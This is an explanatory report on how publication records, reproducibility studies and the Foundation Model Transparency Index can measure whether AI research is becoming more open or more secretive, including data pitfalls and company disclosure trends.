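# Using publication records to measure openness and withholding in AI research

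## What publication records can and cannot show

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many appear, who writes them, what they contain and who cites them. Researchers have recently used it to study whether artificial intelligence is becoming a more open or more secretive field, and their answers differ depending on what they measure. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) found that the share of experimental papers at five leading conferences with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored major AI companies on how much they reveal about their main models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

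Evidence about openness and withholding in AI research comes mostly from the publication record, meaning the papers, preprints and technical reports that people outside an organisation can find and count. This record is easy to collect and goes back decades, but it includes only what researchers chose to make public, which makes it hard to measure what they withheld.

### Research done, research published, detail revealed

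A count of papers alone cannot distinguish between changes in how much research people do, what fraction of it they publish, and how much they reveal in each document.

The amount of research and the fraction published multiply together. Suppose the researchers at a company produce R results in a year and publish a fraction p of them. An observer outside the company then sees

N = R × p

papers, and sees neither R nor p separately. If the company produces 100 results and publishes 60% of them, the observer counts 60 papers. If it produces 150 the next year and publishes 40%, the observer counts 60 again. Nothing seems to have happened, yet the company now keeps 90 results to itself where it used to keep 40.

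A fall in the number of published papers may also mean either less research or more withholding. A drop from 60 papers to 40 fits two explanations equally well: the company cut its research by a third, or it produced 100 results as before but published 40% of them instead of 60%.

Since the published share p cannot exceed 1, the amount of research R must be at least as large as the publication count N. To estimate p, an observer needs a second measurement that does not come from the publications, such as a list of projects begun or a research budget. An observer who knew that R was 150 could divide 60 by 150 and recover the 40%. Companies seldom release such figures. The number of research staff is easier to find and can stand in for R, but only if each employee does about the same amount of research from year to year, and AI tools make that assumption less reliable than it was.

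The formula does not measure disclosure, which here means how much a published document reveals about the code, data, computing power and training procedure behind the work. Publication and disclosure can move in opposite directions. A company may release a long system card (its own document on a model's abilities, risks and tests, usually released along with the model) that reveals almost nothing about how it trained the model. This raises the publication count by one but adds very little disclosure.

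A withheld method is a working research technique that its discoverers use but do not describe in public. Much unpublished research does not fit this definition, because experiments fail, projects stall, and people with a product to ship do not get round to writing things up. Of the 90 unpublished results in the example, 80 might be dead ends and 10 useful techniques, or the reverse. So even if an observer knew both R and p, they could work out how many results stayed inside the company but not how many were useful techniques.

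Poor disclosure is also easier to detect than non-publication, because a reader can open the document and note that it gives no training code. When nobody has written about a method, there is no document to check.

### What there is to keep secret in an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer first chooses an architecture, the layout of the calculation, and collects data such as text, images and computer code. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Leading models process tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI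 Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or has it attempt tasks and rewards success, until it behaves as a usable product.

A developer can keep any part of this recipe secret, but some parts are harder to hide than others.

| Part of the recipe | What it covers | What outsiders can still learn if the developer is silent |
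|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, amounts, filtering, mixture | Little; the weights contain no list of sources |
| Architecture | Layout and number of parameters | Most of it if the weights are downloadable, otherwise informed guesses |
| Training procedure | Stages, settings, rewards | Little, even with the weights in hand |
| Computing power | Number of arithmetic operations used in training | A rough estimate |
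| Code | The programs that ran the training | Little directly, though a full written description lets others write their own |
| Weights | The finished numbers | How the model behaves in use |

Of these, computing power is the easiest for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates it from the hardware a developer used and for how long, or by counting the operations that the architecture and dataset require. Where neither is possible, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose computing power is known. Data and training procedure are the hardest to infer, because a better way of filtering text or setting rewards improves the finished model but can't be identified from it. A withheld method is therefore most likely to involve one of these two.

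A model described as "open" may be only partly open. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download and run it, but the release may not include the data or the training code. Many companies instead offer access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Epoch AI lists certain models as notable for their performance, citations or historical importance, and Stanford HAI reports that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out through an API. Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code and made the training code open source for only four. Because the list is hand-picked, these proportions describe prominent systems, not all models.

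When developers withhold a detail about their models, the statistics on that detail can also become misleading. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while estimates of training computation have kept climbing. The likely cause, as Stanford HAI points out, is that several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without a parameter count. All three are frontier developers, companies that train models among the most capable of their time, so the missing values are probably among the largest. The reported counts alone could therefore suggest that models had stopped growing even if they had not. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the documents available to count are not typical of the work done.

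### How to build a series

A single count means little without an earlier one for comparison. A series is the same measurement repeated over time, and building one requires five decisions. The example here is Stanford HAI's yearly count of AI publications.

1. Choose a population, the full set of things to examine. Stanford HAI takes English-language computer science publications in a large online catalogue.
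2. Choose a unit, the thing that counts as one. Here it is a publication; in other studies it is a company or a model. When Stanford HAI breaks the total down by country, a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country, so the national figures can add up to more than the number of papers.
3. Choose an indicator, a feature that each unit either has or lacks. For Stanford HAI it is whether an automatic classifier, working from details such as title and abstract, labels the publication as AI. For disclosure it might be whether the paper links to its code. A good indicator is one that two people would score the same way, and this favours simple features (is there a link?) over telling ones (does the code reproduce the result?).
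4. Choose a denominator, the total against which to measure. AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in the catalogue.
5. Repeat the measurement with the same rules each year. A change of definition, data source or sample causes a series break, after which the new values are not directly comparable with the old ones. Wan and colleagues, for instance, rewrote their indicators for 2025.

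A company's share of the papers at a conference can be misleading, because the total can change regardless of how much the company publishes. If a company publishes 50 of 500 papers one year and 60 of 1,000 the next, its share falls from 10% to 6% even though it published more.

The two measurements that opened this section can both be right, because they differ in population, unit and indicator. One covers the sharing of code and data in thousands of conference papers, while the other covers what 13 companies disclose on topics ranging from data sources to the effects of their products.

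### Where the records come from, and what they leave out

Conference proceedings are the most selective source. In AI, unlike most sciences, researchers send much of their best work to annual conferences, where other researchers review it before acceptance. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined published 12,026 papers in 2024, which is under 5% of Stanford HAI's total for that year. Proceedings leave out rejected papers, journal articles, documents that companies post on their own websites, and work that nobody submitted. Missing submissions can make the field look more open than it is. If a conference has 100 papers, 60 of them with shared code, and researchers stop submitting 20 of the papers without code, the share with code rises from 60% to 75%, though nobody has become more willing to share.

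arXiv is broader and quicker. It is a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review or without it, and volunteer moderators screen what comes in. In September 2016 it received 9,869 submissions across all fields. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026, a near doubling in two years.

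That does not mean researchers did twice as much research or were twice as willing to publish. The formula N = R × p assumes that each result makes one paper, which is becoming less true on arXiv. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier. Gault (2026), reporting on the same announcement for the news site 404 Media, adds that arXiv has seen more thin papers of narrow scope and more "salami papers", where researchers split one study into several articles. If k is the average number of papers per published result, the count is R × p × k, so a rise in k can keep the count from falling even when R or p falls.

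arXiv's own rules shift the count as well. Since October 2025 its computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, under a notice titled *Attention Authors* (2025). In January 2026, as Gault recounts, arXiv began requiring new authors to obtain an endorsement from an established one. From 1 October 2026 it has limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month, with no more than three active at once. If submissions dip in late 2026, the cap will be the first explanation to check, well ahead of secrecy.

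The broadest source is OpenAlex, a free catalogue that aims to cover scholarly work in every field and from which Stanford HAI draws its count. It lists each paper's title, authors, their employers, place of publication and references, but some of these details are missing or wrong. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the AI publications of 2024. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026), a study of who cites whom, reports that many conference and journal names are missing or confused with one another. To address this, the study matched OpenAlex against DBLP, a specialist catalogue of computer science, by year, order of authors' surnames and similarity of title, which yielded 3.7 million papers with usable records.

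Changes to the OpenAlex catalogue can also be mistaken for changes in publishing. In November 2025 its operators switched to a rebuilt version, and OpenAlex announced 190 million additional works, including datasets and software. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the catalogue before and after the switch for the same publication years, 2018 to 2024. The number of records classed as conference publications fell 42%, from 1,331,331 to 768,808, because the catalogue had changed. An analyst who took the earlier years from the old version and the later years from the new one would wrongly conclude that conference publishing had fallen sharply.

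Missing employer data is the most serious problem for studying company secrecy. A paper counts as industry-affiliated if at least one author lists a company as their employer, and a catalogue can identify such a paper only if it has recorded that employer. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, checked more than 13 million journal articles, mostly from large commercial publishers. In the older version of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 named an institution, compared with 61% of those from 2025; in the rebuilt version, the figures were 84% and 54%. Jahn attributes this partly to publishers that do not pass the information on and partly to technical faults at OpenAlex. The articles come from all fields, so the loss among AI papers may be larger or smaller. But journals carry 62.8% of AI publications by Stanford HAI's count, so the number of company papers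 found in OpenAlex could fall after 2023 even if no company changed what it published.

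## The view that AI research has become more open

Conference papers list their authors' employers on the first page, so researchers who read the papers do not need the incomplete employer data in catalogues. Because there are so many papers, Coakley and colleagues had a language model read every one and answer the same questions about each. Their results are the strongest evidence that AI research has become more open.

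### How a language model read 56,800 papers

The study covers the 56,800 main-track papers from 2014 to 2024 at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, five of the field's most selective conferences. About 8% contain only theory, with no experiments to repeat. The study's percentages refer to the remaining 52,328 experimental papers.

Coakley and colleagues chose seven indicators:

- open code: a link to the code for the paper's method, or a statement that the authors have released it
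- open data: at least one dataset that outsiders can obtain
- data splits: how the authors divided the data between training and testing
- pseudocode: the algorithm written out in code-like steps
- hardware: the processors that ran the experiments
- software: the supporting programs, with version numbers
- experimental setup: training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights

The definitions of open data and open code are fairly loose. A paper that uses a well-known public dataset counts as having open data, even if its authors release no data of their own. A link to code counts as open code even if the link is broken, but a promise to release code later does not.

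The researchers refined the wording of the questions using 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016 that Gundersen and Kjensmo had labelled by hand for a 2018 study. For each question, the model had to give an answer and a supporting quotation from the paper. The researchers compared the answers with the human labels, read the quotations where the two disagreed, and reworded the question until accuracy stopped improving. They started with 20 questions and dropped those that the model answered poorly or that had the same answer for nearly every paper. The remaining nine covered the seven indicators, whether the paper is experimental, and whether any author works for a company. After considering 17 models, they chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could process the whole collection for an estimated $222.

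Because the 400 papers were old and came from only two of the conferences, the researchers also drew 160 papers at random from the full collection and labelled them by hand. The model's labels matched the human labels on open code for 93% of these papers and on open data for 94%. Agreement was lowest on experimental setup, at 80%. Errors of this size would need correcting before anyone relied on a change of a few percentage points, but the changes in code sharing are much larger.

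### What changed between 2014 and 2024

| Share of experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both open code and open data | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven indicators | 8% | 43% |
| All seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Most of the change is in code, because most papers already used public data in 2014. Papers with both code and data became more common than papers with neither around 2017. The conferences also grew tenfold over the period, so the number of experimental papers with both code and data rose from about 120 a year to more than 7,000.

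An earlier study found a similar rise by a different method. In *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to recognise sentences in which authors announce their own code, and ran it on 36,679 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers with code grew from about 5% in 2010 to about 35% in 2019. They found that 8.1% of the links no longer led to any code.

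Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, went further and tried to download the code for papers from 2021 to 2025. They found that, across ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined, the share of papers with downloadable code for training or testing a model rose from 38% in 2021 to 49% in 2024. So the increase was real in the sense that people could obtain the code for more papers.

The level is well below 69%, though. Dead links and empty repositories (online folders for code) explain part of the gap. Definitions explain some of the rest, because Hicsonmez and colleagues included theoretical papers and did not count code that authors had attached as a supplementary file. For the same three conferences in 2024, *Paper2Code* (2025) gives a much lower share, 19.5%, because it counts only papers whose abstract links to GitHub, the most popular code-sharing website. Figures for "open code" are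 therefore comparable only within a single series.

The rise may have ended in 2025, which Coakley and colleagues do not cover. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing that year at all five conferences they examined, including two on computer vision. Their counts support this more clearly for some kinds of code than for others. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined, the share of papers with any downloadable code stayed at 49%, but the share with training code fell from 46% to 40%. Training code also became less common at both vision conferences. This decline is a concern because training code reveals more about how researchers built a model than testing code does. Some of the decline may reflect technical errors. At NeurIPS, the number of links that failed to download rose from 858 in 2024 to 2,067 in 2025, and the program used for the counts sometimes mistakes links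 to other people's tools for the paper's own code.

### Whether other researchers could repeat the results

Sharing code and data is useful partly because it helps other researchers reproduce a result, meaning that they follow the original documentation and reach the same conclusions. Researchers used to measure reproducibility by hand. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code, and succeeded with 63.5%. Gundersen and Kjensmo instead inferred a rate of 26% from the documentation in their sample of 400 papers. The methods and samples differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. Raff's result does show that a paper without code can still disclose its method if the description is good enough, so counts of open code somewhat understate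 disclosure.

To estimate a trend, Coakley and colleagues borrowed two success rates from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. That team reproduced 86% of the papers that came with both code and data, and 33% of those that came with data only. Coakley and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of papers in that category and added the results:

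estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and open data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

The share of papers with open data rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. The share with both open data and code rose from 11% to 64%, so the share with open data only fell from 57% to 27%.

- 2014: 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% = 9.5% + 18.8% = about 28%
- 2024: 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 55.0% + 8.9% = about 64%

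Papers without open data add nothing to either total, because no success rate exists for them. This in effect counts them all as failures, and some of the rise comes from there being fewer of them. Among papers with open data, the same method gives an increase from 42% to 70%.

The two success rates come from very few papers. Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most-cited experimental papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. The 86% rate is 6 papers out of 7, and the 33% rate is 5 out of 15. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 97% for the first rate and 15% to 58% for the second.

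These rates also include partial successes, where only some of a paper's experiments gave matching results. Gundersen and colleagues counted five full successes among the seven papers with code and data, and one among the fifteen with data alone. With these stricter rates, the formula gives 12% for 2014 and 48% for 2024.

The estimate rises under either definition because papers moved from the category with the lower success rate to the one with the higher rate, but its level is much less certain than its direction. A 2024 experiment on a large model may be harder to repeat than an equally well-documented 2014 experiment, since few outsiders have the necessary hardware. The formula would miss any such change because it assumes that both success rates stayed the same.

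One finding by Gundersen and colleagues makes yes-or-no indicators more credible. As long as researchers had shared some code that others could read, gaps in the code or its documentation did not make reproduction more likely to fail. Poorly described data was a bigger obstacle. If this holds beyond these 22 papers, recording whether code exists captures much of what matters for reproducing a result.

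### Whether conference rules caused the rise

Conferences began asking for better documentation during the same period. The first was NeurIPS, which in 2019 introduced a checklist for authors and a policy that encouraged them to release code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes both. Authors answered the checklist's questions about their data, code and experiments when they submitted a paper. The policy expected code only for accepted papers, by the deadline for the final version, and did not require it. Common objections were that some datasets are confidential, that company code contains intellectual property, and that some experiments need too much computing power for anyone to repeat.

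AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR began inviting authors to add a reproducibility statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues tested whether documentation improved faster after these changes. For each of seven indicators at each of five conferences, they fitted one trend line to the years before the change and another to the years after, and compared the slopes. The slope rose in 15 of the 35 cases. If each slope had been equally likely to rise or fall, 15 or more rises would occur 84% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that checklists helped. Hardware was the exception, with a steeper slope at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, annual growth in the share of papers naming their hardware rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

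This is weak evidence that checklists did nothing. For ICML, the second trend line is based on just two years. An indicator that is already common also has little room to grow, so its slope tends to flatten whatever the conference does. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the rise began before the rules. Across all five conferences, open code increased by 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019 and by 5.8 afterwards.

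Checklists may also have affected the measurement. In one NeurIPS paper from 2022, the language model counted a "Yes" on the printed checklist as open code, although the human labeller had recorded none. If the model often made this mistake, some of the later increase in open code would come from the checklist rather than from more sharing. Authors' answers are also not always reliable. In 2019, about 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had provided code with their submission, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those papers.

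Authors had reasons to share code even when it wasn't required. Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores to submissions with code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Neither comparison proves that sharing code raises scores or citations, since better or more ambitious papers may be more likely to include it. But researchers who believe that it does have a good reason to release their code, at least if they value citations more than keeping a lead over competitors.

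### More publications and more public code

Public research has also grown outside these five conferences. The yearly number of AI publications more than doubled between 2013 and 2024, although Stanford HAI reports that growth slowed to 6.3% in 2024. The number of AI projects on GitHub rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, and grew by 23.7% in 2025. On Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, yearly model uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, and dataset uploads quadrupled.

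Many of these projects are personal experiments that attract little attention. Only 206,880 of the GitHub projects, under 4%, have ten or more stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Still, that smaller group has grown in a similar way to the total. The count also misses public code on Chinese platforms such as Gitee.

These totals support the view that outsiders have far more AI research to work with than they did a decade ago. But the totals would also rise if researchers did more work and published the same fraction of it, so they do not show that the fraction has grown.

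### What the company papers show

If companies were becoming more secretive, one might expect their conference papers to reveal less than university papers. Earlier hand-coded studies did find that company authors shared less. Pineau and colleagues report that at NeurIPS in 2019, academics were also more likely than company authors to release code, and that company authors often added theirs only in the final version of their papers.

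Coakley and colleagues found that the overall pattern reversed. They compared papers that had at least one company author with papers that had none, checking which group had the higher rate on each indicator at each conference in each year. Academic papers led in most comparisons from 2014 to 2017, and company papers have led in most since 2018. Over the whole period, company papers led in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the evidence for a reversal is the change in which group led after 2017.

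The reversal does not extend to code, which academic papers shared at a higher rate at all five conferences in both 2022 and 2024. Company papers made up for this mainly by using open data and describing their data splits, and at most conferences by giving more detail about their experimental setup. Counting which group is ahead also ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of half a percentage point counts as much as one of twenty points.

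Meanwhile, the share of papers with a company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the two trends may be connected. Companies may now submit mostly work that resembles academic research, and may be willing to include code and data because these "may no longer offer a competitive edge".

This selection effect could make companies look more open as they withheld more. For example, a company might have 50 studies that could help a rival and 50 that could not, and be willing to share code for 10 of the first group and 35 of the second. If it publishes everything, 45% of its papers have code. If it then stops publishing the first group, 35 of its remaining 50 papers have code, or 70%. Its papers now look better documented, even though it publishes half as many and releases less code.

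A company that had sincerely decided to document its work better would produce the same rise. The seven indicators cannot separate the two explanations, because they describe only the papers companies chose to submit. The definition of a company paper adds to the difficulty. Among the 400 papers used to tune the questions, 69 had a company author, but only 11 were written entirely by people in industry. In joint papers, the university authors may be the ones who insist on good documentation.

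The falling company share also does not prove that companies are withholding more. Coakley and colleagues say the number of industry papers declined, but the chart they cite shows a percentage. The five conferences published 82% more papers in 2024 than in 2021, so the number of company papers would have fallen only if the company share fell by more than about 45%. Companies could also have cut back on research, or published it elsewhere, including on their own websites.

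## The view that the leading companies are closing

A company can publish well-documented conference papers while revealing little about the product it sells. People who think AI is becoming more secretive therefore look at what each company discloses about its main model. Most of their evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other American universities has published three times since October 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

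### How the index scores a company

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns one point for each that it satisfies. Wan and colleagues, who produced the 2025 edition, divide them into three groups:

- 34 on what went into the model, including data, computing power, training methods and cost
- 30 on the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and release
- 36 on what happens after release, including usage figures, rules for users and reports of incidents

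Each indicator has notes that define a sufficient answer. For one indicator, a company must disclose the computing power used in the final training run, and for another, the five largest sources of licensed data. A company that trained its model on rented computers and does not know how much energy they used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure.

Only about ten of the 100 indicators cover how developers did the technical work, such as how they processed the data or what stages the training went through. A low score is therefore not evidence that a developer withheld a method. Developers can also lose points for omitting other information. OpenAI, for example, lost one in 2025 for not naming the supplier of its computing power.

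The 2025 scores came out of a four-step process:

1. The team asked 23 companies to answer all 100 indicators for their flagship model, and seven did.
2. The team chose six important companies that had not submitted a report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and wrote reports for them from public documents.
3. Two team members scored each report independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
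4. The team sent every company its provisional scores. Companies had a week to make a first reply, and many then argued their case by email or in meetings.

On average, companies used their replies to clarify, correct or add to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average score. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into responding to the index team.

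### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score was 37 in 2023, when the team assessed ten developers. It rose to 58 in 2024, with 14 developers, and fell to 40 in 2025, with 13. The latest edition dates from December 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
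|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025. The exceptions were IBM, whose 95 is the highest score any company has received, and Writer, an American firm that sells AI to other businesses. The French company Mistral fell furthest and earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

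Companies also became less willing to take part. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The lists differed, with 19 developers in 2024 and 23 in 2025. But of the 14 developers that submitted reports in 2024, only seven did so again in 2025, and no others did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025. One company told the team that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said that its staff were too busy.

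### How much of the fall is real

The average would have fallen even if no company had changed its practices, because the list of companies changed. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Comparing only companies that appear in both editions removes this effect, but the result depends on which of those companies are counted.

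| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 51.8 | 38.3 | −13.5 |

For the nine companies, the fall is about a third as large as the headline figure. The large gains at IBM and Writer also obscure how widespread the decline was. The median score fell from 55 to 41 among the nine and from 56 to 41 among the seven.

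The last row is the most relevant to whether leading companies are closing, because it leaves out IBM and Writer, which do not build models that compete with the most capable ones. The four companies in it averaged 44.5 in 2023 and were below that by 2025. Meta accounts for much of the decline. The average for the other three rose from 41 to 49, then fell back to 41.

A measure of how much the most important developers disclose today should include the newcomers DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Their low scores can't show that any company became more secretive, because nobody had scored these three before.

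#### The reports that companies write themselves

In 2023 the index team searched the internet for each company's disclosures. In 2024 it instead asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only four points above the 2023 average.

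The new facts were real disclosures, because the team published the reports. But companies disclosed them because they were asked, and a company's score could fall again once it stopped answering. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and that change alone may explain part of the decline in their scores.

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that left it to the team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies know facts outsiders cannot find, and that companies that refuse to write a report may be more secretive anyway. To separate these explanations, they looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights, so it should matter little who writes the report. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally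 much smaller than the overall gap, which suggests that both explanations apply.

The 2023 average may also have been too low. For the six reports the team wrote in 2025, it had an AI agent search the same sources as its human researchers. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information that the researchers had missed, although it also missed things they found. If the team overlooked a similar amount in 2023, some of the later rise came from better searching.

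#### The rewritten indicators

The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, though *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched the project, said later editions would adjust them. For 2025 the team kept only nine unchanged, created 36 by modifying, merging or splitting others, and wrote 55 new ones.

Many of the changes made points harder to earn. Companies could previously get a point for any clear description of several abilities, even one as vague as "text generation". They now have to list the abilities they specifically targeted in post-training. A test of the model counts as reproducible only if its code and prompts are public. A few changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

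The scoring rules changed between 2024 and 2025, so the smaller declines are hard to interpret. Stricter rules could easily explain drops of two to nine points, such as those at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta's 29-point loss, since IBM gained 31 points under the same rules. Still, new indicators can affect companies differently, and only rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules would show by how much.

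#### The models behind the scores

Each score describes one flagship model, and those models are not always a year apart. The team scored Meta on Llama 2 in 2023 and 2024, then on Llama 4 in 2025. It scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in the first two editions and on o3 in the third. The declines at both companies therefore reflect choices made over roughly two years.

Mistral's flagship changed from a model with open weights to one that customers can use only through the company's API. Mistral lost points on several indicators as a result, but the index does not count other models that a company may still release openly.

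### Details that companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of closing comes from Wan and colleagues, who compared what companies had written about the same subjects in different years and found that some details had disappeared. This evidence does not depend on the scores.

| Company | Detail | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Computing power used in training | 6 × 10²³ operations | Not disclosed |
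| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Chips used in training | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Weights of the flagship model | Open | Closed |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It still had the third-highest score in 2025, so a company can disclose a lot by industry standards while no longer publishing some of the most useful numbers.

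Meta lost a point for its 2025 answer on hardware, but an outsider can still estimate the computing power from total chip-hours and the type of chip. Meta's other omissions matter more for detecting withheld methods. It stopped describing the stages of its training, the objectives at each stage, and the instructions it gave to people who produced training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

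Wan and colleagues offer these cases as examples, not as a complete count of the details that companies stopped or started disclosing. The cases show that some companies stopped publishing kinds of information they used to publish, but not how common this was.

Companies also wrote longer answers in 2025 than before, partly because the team asked for more self-contained answers and partly because companies now explained why they were not answering. An indicator based on document length would have recorded the longer answers as an improvement.

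### What notable models disclose

The transparency index covers about a dozen companies over three years. Epoch AI's list of notable models covers more developers and a longer period, and it also shows disclosure falling. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as unreleased training code. Stanford HAI found in its AI Index that most notable models had unreleased training code by 2023, and the gap kept growing. In 2025, 80 models had unreleased training code and four had open-source training code.

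Some of that change comes from a shift in who builds the models. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities alone produced one, and the industry share has grown steadily over the past decade. If companies have always released less code than universities, the share of notable models with released training code would fall as companies built more of them, even if no company changed its policy. Either way, outsiders can inspect the training code of fewer important models.

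The frontier developers that leave out parameter counts also leave out how much data they used and how long training took. Two of them, OpenAI and Google, together produced 31 of the 95 models.

Even computing power is becoming harder to estimate for the strongest models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reviewed Epoch AI's data on the leading model at each point in time. No developer had reported the computing power for any of these models, and for almost all of those from the past year, Epoch AI could not produce even a rough estimate. Where estimates exist, they can be wrong by a factor of up to 30.

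Researchers study the frontier using lists such as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by computing power used in training when it came out. As companies stop reporting how much computing power they used, deciding which models belong on the list increasingly depends on estimates.

Ritchie argues that publishing the amount of computing power used would also help outsiders understand why AI is improving. Models get better because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better training methods. If outsiders don't know how much computing power was used, they can't tell how much of the progress comes from better methods, including unpublished ones.

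Open-weight models leave some of the same gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Complete releases do exist outside the large companies. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

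In the transparency index, the five developers whose flagship models have open weights scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, below the overall average.

### How companies came to disclose less

OpenAI made an early and much-debated decision to withhold a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It said that people might misuse the full model, for example to produce misleading news articles. It also withheld the dataset and the training code. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had published a paper on the model's design from the start, so it mainly withheld the trained model rather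 than the method.

By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding the method too. Its GPT-4 technical report described test results at length but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

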